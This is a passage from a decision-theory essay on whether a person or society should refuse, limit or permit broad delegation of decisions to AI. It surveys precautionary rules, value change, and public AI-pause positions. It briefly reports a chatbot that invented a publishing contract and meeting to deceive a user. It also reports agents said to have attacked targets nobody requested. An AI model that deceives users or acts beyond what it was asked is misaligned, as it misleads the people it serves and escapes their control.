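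The delegator can imagine disasters for all three options. Broad delegation might trap her in a life she hates, but refusing might leave her just as miserable, and limited delegation might combine the worst of both. If she has to avoid every possible disaster, she can't choose any of them.

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is a good reply to Manson, because it lets the chooser ignore disasters for which she has no evidence. It is less helpful against u4, because she could realistically come to resent doing so much for herself if her employer, bank and friends all relied on AI.

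Turner and Hartzell also question how much evidence makes a threat realistic. If the slightest sign of harm is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat. People's intuitions about harm are also often wrong. For years people thought that forest fires always harmed the environment, which ecologists now deny. But if the chooser demands strong evidence, she can't use the rule where the science is uncertain, which is where she wanted to use it. So for the delegator, requiring threats to be realistic rules out wild fears but doesn't guarantee that any option will pass.

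### Judging steps singly or together

A chooser can also avoid paralysis by ignoring any chance of catastrophe below some threshold, say 5%. Suppose the delegator hands over one kind of decision a year for twenty years, starting with her shopping and ending with her vote. Each step carries an independent 1% chance of trapping her in a life she hates, so each one passes. But the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is

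1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%, so the twenty steps together fail badly. By the end she has delegated nearly everything. She has permitted broad delegation in instalments, although the rule would have excluded the same plan if she had judged it as a whole.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the risks precaution is meant to guard against typically build up over time like this. A precautionary rule can therefore protect a person only if it covers her choices over time. Such a rule is hard to follow. The sixth step raises the delegator's total risk from 4.9% to 5.9%, but a realistic threshold is vague, so one more step never seems to matter. She may also ignore risks she has already survived. If the first five steps went well, taking the sixth exposes her to only a 1% chance of disaster, and she can reason the same way before every later step.

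Expected utility depends much less on how she groups her choices. If each step is worth 2 points to her and a catastrophe would take away 100, one step gains her 1 point on average and all twenty together gain her about 22, so she goes ahead either way.

Stefánsson describes the same problem for regulators. A rule with a threshold may allow each of several chemicals but forbid the whole set, even if the chemicals don't interact. To avoid this, a regulator would have to evaluate together every product and policy she will ever consider, which nobody can do.

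In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, such as better medical care. Precaution will probably favour going ahead each time if governments judge these decisions one by one, but restraint if they judge them all together. The principle doesn't determine which decisions to group together, and Vredenburgh expects that to depend on culture and political habits. Since governments have been short-sighted about climate change, she doubts they will group enough decisions together to justify a ban on powerful AI.

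Vredenburgh compares some AI risks to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank in trouble could still borrow from the others, so no single failure prompted stricter rules. Then reserves fell so low that a shock could bring down the whole system. As companies and governments build AI into more and more connected institutions, it could weaken society in a similar way. Central banks now run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh thinks researchers need to develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI.

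An individual can deal with part of this problem more easily than a government can. If the delegator plans to take all twenty steps, she has no good reason to judge them separately, and she can set a limit on the total risk before she starts. She could also run a stress test by making all her decisions herself for a month each year. But the steps may also change her values. By the tenth, she may no longer see the life she once feared as a catastrophe, and she could then raise her limit without feeling that she had broken it.

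## Which rules favour refusing, limiting or permitting broad delegation to AI?

The recommendations below apply each rule to the delegator's choice, using the original scores. Rules that need a credal set use the one spanned by p1, p2 and p3.

| Rule | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, counting only final values | Permit under p1, limit under p2, refuse under p3 | If present values get more than half the weight, limit under all three |
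| E-admissibility or maximality alone | Any of the three | Without p3 in the set, refusing drops out |
| Gamma-maximin; Levi's rule with a cautious second step | Refuse | Without p3 in the set, limit |
| Maximin | Refuse | Limit if every u3 score is just over 15 points higher, or if limited delegation can't turn her against AI |
| Hurwicz rule | Refuse, limit or permit, as the weight on the best outcome rises | The weight itself, which evidence can't settle |
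| Minimax regret | Limit | Refuse if a point under u3 counts about 3.7 times as much, or if certain new options appear |
| Gardiner's core principle | Choose limiting over permitting | It doesn't apply if she cares much about the gains she would miss |
| Precautionary rule with a threshold of 20 | Exclude permitting, then limit under p1 or p2 and refuse under p3 | A threshold above 30 also excludes limiting |

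She permits broad delegation only if she is fairly confident that she will embrace it, or if she gives the best outcomes a lot of weight. Otherwise she chooses between refusing and limiting it. That choice depends largely on whether the assumptions behind the invented numbers hold, such as that she can really take decisions back and that life without AI will stay as good as it is now.

### When limiting is more than a compromise

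The fact that limited delegation lies between refusing and permitting is not in itself a reason to choose it. Suppose it were worth exactly the average of the other two options under each utility function (72.5 under u1, 47.5 under u2 and 22.5 under u3). Its expected utility would then also be the average of theirs, so it could never beat both, whatever the chooser's credences. Minimax regret would still favour it, because that rule selects the option whose largest shortfall from the best is smallest, and limited delegation's would be only 27.5.

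In the original example, limiting scores 12.5 points above that average under u2 and 7.5 above it under u3, but 2.5 below it under u1. Figures like these are plausible if she can delegate the decisions that bore her, such as comparing insurance policies, and keep the ones she cares about, such as how to vote, but much less so if a company chooses which half of her decisions to automate.

Limited delegation may also change her less. The example assumed that her credences are the same whichever option she takes. Suppose instead that limiting is half as likely as permitting to change her values in either direction, so that under p3 she has a 0.4 chance of turning against AI if she limits and a 0.8 chance if she permits. Limiting then scores 60, 53.5 and 48.5 under p1, p2 and p3, and beats refusing under every function in her set. Gamma-maximin and Levi's rule both switch from refusing to limiting,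 and would do so even if limiting reduced the chance of change by just over a third. Maximin still recommends refusing, because it does not depend on how likely she is to change.

The case for limiting is weakest when the main benefit comes only with near-total delegation. An AI that manages her savings but has no information about her spending or job offers may do little better than she would. Suppose limited delegation is worth 48 to an enthusiast instead of 70. Its expected utility is then 46.8 under p1, barely above the 45 for refusing, and 42.6 under p2, below it. Even minimax regret, the rule most favourable to compromise, switches to permitting, because an enthusiast with only limited delegation would fall 52 points short of the best option.

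### Taking decisions back

Limiting delegation also depends on the chooser being able to stop, and a right to cancel does not guarantee this if she loses the skill or the wish to decide for herself. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research on escalation of commitment, which finds that people persist longer with a failing course of action if they have already invested in it.

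Suppose limited delegation might slide into broad delegation without her deciding on it. Under p2, she should refuse once the chance of this is above one in six. The precautionary rule excludes limiting as soon as the slide is a realistic threat, because limiting could then leave her at 0. Under minimax regret, limiting ties with permitting. Only someone with credences like p1 has little to fear, since the slide would probably be an improvement by the values she expects to have.

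In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that such slides can be hard to notice. Ji takes three terms from Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions. A person opts when she knowingly faces a life-changing choice and makes it her own. She converts when something overrides her agency and moves her to new values, and she drifts when a series of small steps commits her to a new life before she realises it. Ji worries that AI can make converting and drifting look like opting. A system ranks her options, she accepts the top one, and everyone, including her, thinks she chose it.

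One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, then promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and 30% of royalties. It told him where in his town to meet an agent, but the meeting never took place. When he realised the chatbot had made everything up, he printed more than 500 pages of chat records and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

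He hadn't delegated any decision to the chatbot, but by the time he decided to prepare for the meeting, it had shaped what he was hoping for. So the line between refusing and limiting delegation is less clear than the running example suggests, because a person can make every decision herself and still let AI influence what she wants.

Ji says the case is extreme, and the argument is conceptual, with no measurement of how often people drift. Teachers, families and markets have always shaped people's ambitions too, but Ji thinks AI is distinctive because it can make one future look settled before a person has had time to test it. The danger is greater for people with few trusted advisers and little money to recover from a mistake.

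Some of the remedies Ji proposes would make limited delegation easier to reverse. Institutions would record the assumptions behind each recommendation, let people revisit decisions that AI had shaped, and help them return to paths they had given up. A right to cancel is worth much less if the delegator has nothing to go back to, so for her this could mean keeping a pension adviser she can phone, or a job in which she still makes some decisions unaided.

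### The worst case, and the price of avoiding it

Sunstein discusses maximin as a rule for regulating AI under Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. He thinks maximin is harder to defend if avoiding the worst case would be very expensive, would give up large benefits or "miracles", or would create new, equally uncertain risks.

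Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and losses of $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, a regulator who doesn't know the probabilities has to ban it. Sunstein thinks the regulator could reasonably allow it if a loss of $10 million isn't very serious. He also imagines a society that faces a long list of possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends money to eliminate even one of them, it may have none left to prevent very bad harms that are 90% likely.

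His final position is more cautious than these examples suggest. When the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks it is reasonable to take strong protective measures, including against AI, even if some turn out to be unnecessary. This gives the delegator limited support, because she can usually wait and learn from the people who go first.

Sunstein also suggests a way to decide without exact probabilities when the uncertainty has known bounds. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it without waiting to find out more. The delegator can't use this method with her original figures, because refusing is worth 45 and limiting is worth between 37 and 60. If limited delegation is half as likely to change her, limiting is worth at least 48.5, so the method favours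 it over refusing.

All of these comparisons assume that refusing keeps its score of 45. That becomes doubtful once most people around her rely on AI, as in the version with u4.

Refusing to delegate may not keep the chooser's values as they are, either. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to what an algorithm showed people altered the emotions they expressed. Expressed emotions are very different from core values, but the participants were affected without having delegated anything important to the algorithm. They also cite evidence that generative AI improves individual creative work but makes the work as a whole less varied, which can shift shared standards of quality. Even if a novelist refuses to use AI, her readers' tastes may change, and eventually so may her own.

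### How much anyone knows about the change

The two chatbot experiments lasted days or weeks, so they can't show what years of delegation would do. Evidence about other technologies helps only a little. In a randomised experiment before the 2018 US elections, which Kanwal and Tran also cite, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This offers some hope that giving up a technology can reverse its effects. But these people hadn't relied on Facebook to choose their jobs or manage their savings, so they had much less to take back than people who delegate broadly to AI would.

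Better evidence supports the claim that choosing something can itself change what people want. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected option less, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. Most people's preferences about living with broad delegation are probably weak or uncertain. The delegator should therefore be somewhat more confident that she will be content with her choice, but this is true whether she refuses or permits delegation, so it doesn't help her decide. This effect also gives her another reason to discount the testimony of satisfied customers.

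None of this evidence would justify dropping p3, under which she will very probably turn against delegation, or relying on p3 alone. So if she follows gamma-maximin or Levi's cautious rule, she can't move from refusing delegation to limiting it just by narrowing her credences. She needs grounds for thinking that limited delegation would change her less, or that refusing is worse than it looks.

### Designing AI that leaves options open

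So far the delegator has had to protect herself. Kanwal and Tran would give part of this job to AI systems. They want designers to treat a user's preferences as something the system affects, and to limit how far and how fast it may change them. They compare the system's behaviour, π, with a baseline, π₀, such as interfering as little as possible. The influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

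where θₜ stands for the user's preferences at that time and d is a measure of distance. The two expectations are the average preferences that would result from the system's behaviour and from the baseline. Δ(t) must stay below one limit at every step, and the sum of all the steps must stay below another.

Because the formula compares averages, it could miss the change the delegator fears most. If a system turned half its users into enthusiasts and the other half into opponents, the shifts might cancel out, leaving the measured influence close to zero. Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Kanwal and Tran say that a teaching system might be better compared with a human tutor than with no help. They add that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction.

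Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter test from earlier work by Carroll and colleagues. A system passes if its action is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might have. They expect this test to recommend inaction in many real cases, and it does so in the running example. Limited delegation is worse than refusing under u3, so only refusing passes, although it is the worst option by her present values.

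Their own, less rigid proposal for such cases is that the less confident a system is about what a person wants, the more it should favour actions that preserve or widen her ability to shape her own future. An assistant built this way might avoid signing her up to long contracts and hand some decisions back to her without being asked. In effect, this would make broad delegation more like limited delegation.

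This depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. If it wrongly predicted with high confidence that she would embrace delegation, it would not hold back. Kanwal and Tran also say that a system must not narrow a person's practical options or her ability to form new judgments, but they offer no formula for avoiding this. For now, the delegator would have to trust the company's claim that its assistant was leaving her free to change her mind.

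### When a society decides

A person who chooses for herself ends up with one set of values, but in a society different people can end up with each of the possible sets. Suppose p1 described shares of a population instead of one person's credences. Broad delegation would then leave 60% of people at 100, 20% at 50 and 20% at 0. The average is still 70, but the opponents are now real people, and other people's gains don't make up for their losses. Briggs gives priority to people's actual preferences, but that doesn't settle the choice here because people actually have all three kinds.

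Sunstein cites experiments in which people chose principles for distributing goods. Most preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum to either the highest average alone or the best possible result for the worst-off. If the minimum is 20, this principle rules out broad delegation for everyone, and limited delegation is the best policy, with an average of 60 compared with 45 for refusing.

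A society can also let its members choose differently. Enthusiasts could delegate nearly everything and opponents nothing, which would be better than imposing one arrangement on everybody. This works only if people can tell in advance which group they will belong to, and if those who refuse can still get a job, a loan and a doctor's appointment. A government can't do much about the first condition, but it could help with the second, for example by requiring banks to keep some human staff.

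Broad delegation will also change the values of people who have no say in the decision. An adult who votes for it and later regrets it can at least remember what she used to care about. Children who grow up with AI making most decisions may never have anything like the values she held when she voted, so they have nothing to compare their lives with. Their contentment would be weak evidence that their parents chose well.

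A government that isn't sure what to do can start with a small trial. In a regulatory sandbox, which the European Union's AI Act provides for, companies test a product under supervision for a limited time. A regulator can go wrong by banning something beneficial or by allowing something harmful, and a trial makes both mistakes less serious while the regulator learns more. Precaution and innovation are then compatible, provided people accept that neither mistake is infinitely bad. A trial won't settle the disagreement if some people think that no benefit could make up for any loss of human judgment, or that nothing should ever delay innovation.

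Sandboxes work best for products with a definite use, such as a system that approves loans. Nobody can list everything people will do with general-purpose AI, so nobody can estimate how much harm a mistake would do. Changes in values are even harder to test. A one-year trial can't reveal a change that takes ten years, and volunteers who like the product at the end may like it because of how it has changed them.

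Rivals create a different problem. Suppose two countries each have to decide whether to refuse or delegate, and the scores for one of them are as follows. (The numbers are made up, and the other country faces the same ones.)

| | The other country refuses | The other country delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 45 | 20 |
| Delegate | 60 | 35 |

Each country does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and get 35, although both would get 45 if both refused. Maximin also favours delegating if they choose separately, because the worst result of delegating is 35 and the worst result of refusing is 20. If they could make a binding agreement, maximin would instead favour refusing together.

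Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about bans on AI development. If unrest over lost jobs led Europe to ban it, the United States and China might carry on, and countries without a ban could expect much faster growth. Discontented workers in one country have little influence on policy in another. They also describe "point of no return" dynamics, in which AI becomes harder to remove the more widely an economy uses it. A country that plans to delegate a little and reconsider later may therefore be unable to withdraw, even if each citizen has the right to cancel.

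A few limits on automation have lasted. Cappelen and colleagues mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law partly inspired by worries about automation. But New Jersey loses very little by keeping a ban that other states don't have, while a country that kept AI out of its companies or army while others used it could lose a great deal.

### Where recent public positions fall

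Public arguments about AI are mostly about whether to build more capable systems, not how many decisions to hand over to AI. These questions are separate, since a country could stop developing new models and still let the existing ones run most of its offices. We can still place some recent positions on the scale from refusing to permitting delegation.

The Statement on Superintelligence favours something close to refusal, but only for AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, released the statement on 22 October 2025 with signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for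 AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

Signatories describe the statement in different ways. One, writing in Asia Times, presents it as a call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell and also says that leading figures want controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. A signatory could therefore consistently support a good deal of delegation to less powerful systems.

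The press release's reasons for the prohibition are mainly about safety and power. They include extinction, threats to national security, lost jobs, and the erosion of freedom, dignity and human control. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt comes closest to the worry that AI will change the delegator's values when he asks whether AI needs to "turn us all into slop junkies", but the case for the prohibition doesn't depend on that worry.

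Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is closer to the middle. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began his campaign for a slowdown, gives two reasons for it. AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI improves itself and slow the development of the most capable models. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,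 2026).

Amodei's reasons are also about safety: losing control of AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first. But part of his argument applies to the delegator's problem. He denies that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Similarly, the delegator's chance of turning against AI may depend on how she delegates, and the case for limiting delegation is much stronger if it does.

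The response from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closer to refusing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would favour resuming as slowly as possible without losing. This is a reasonable answer to the two-country problem, since it aims for both countries to refuse but has a plan in case that fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

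The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 comes closest to permitting broad delegation. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

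None of these positions applies maximin, or any other rule, to uncertainty about future values. A person could accept every safety measure Amodei proposes and still face the delegator's choice, because an AI that never escaped control or helped a terrorist could still change what she cares about. The Statement's demand for public support comes closest to addressing this, but it matters a lot when the public is asked. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. If people change their minds after ten years of relying on ever more capable AI, they may have learned that it is safe, or the AI may have changed what they want.
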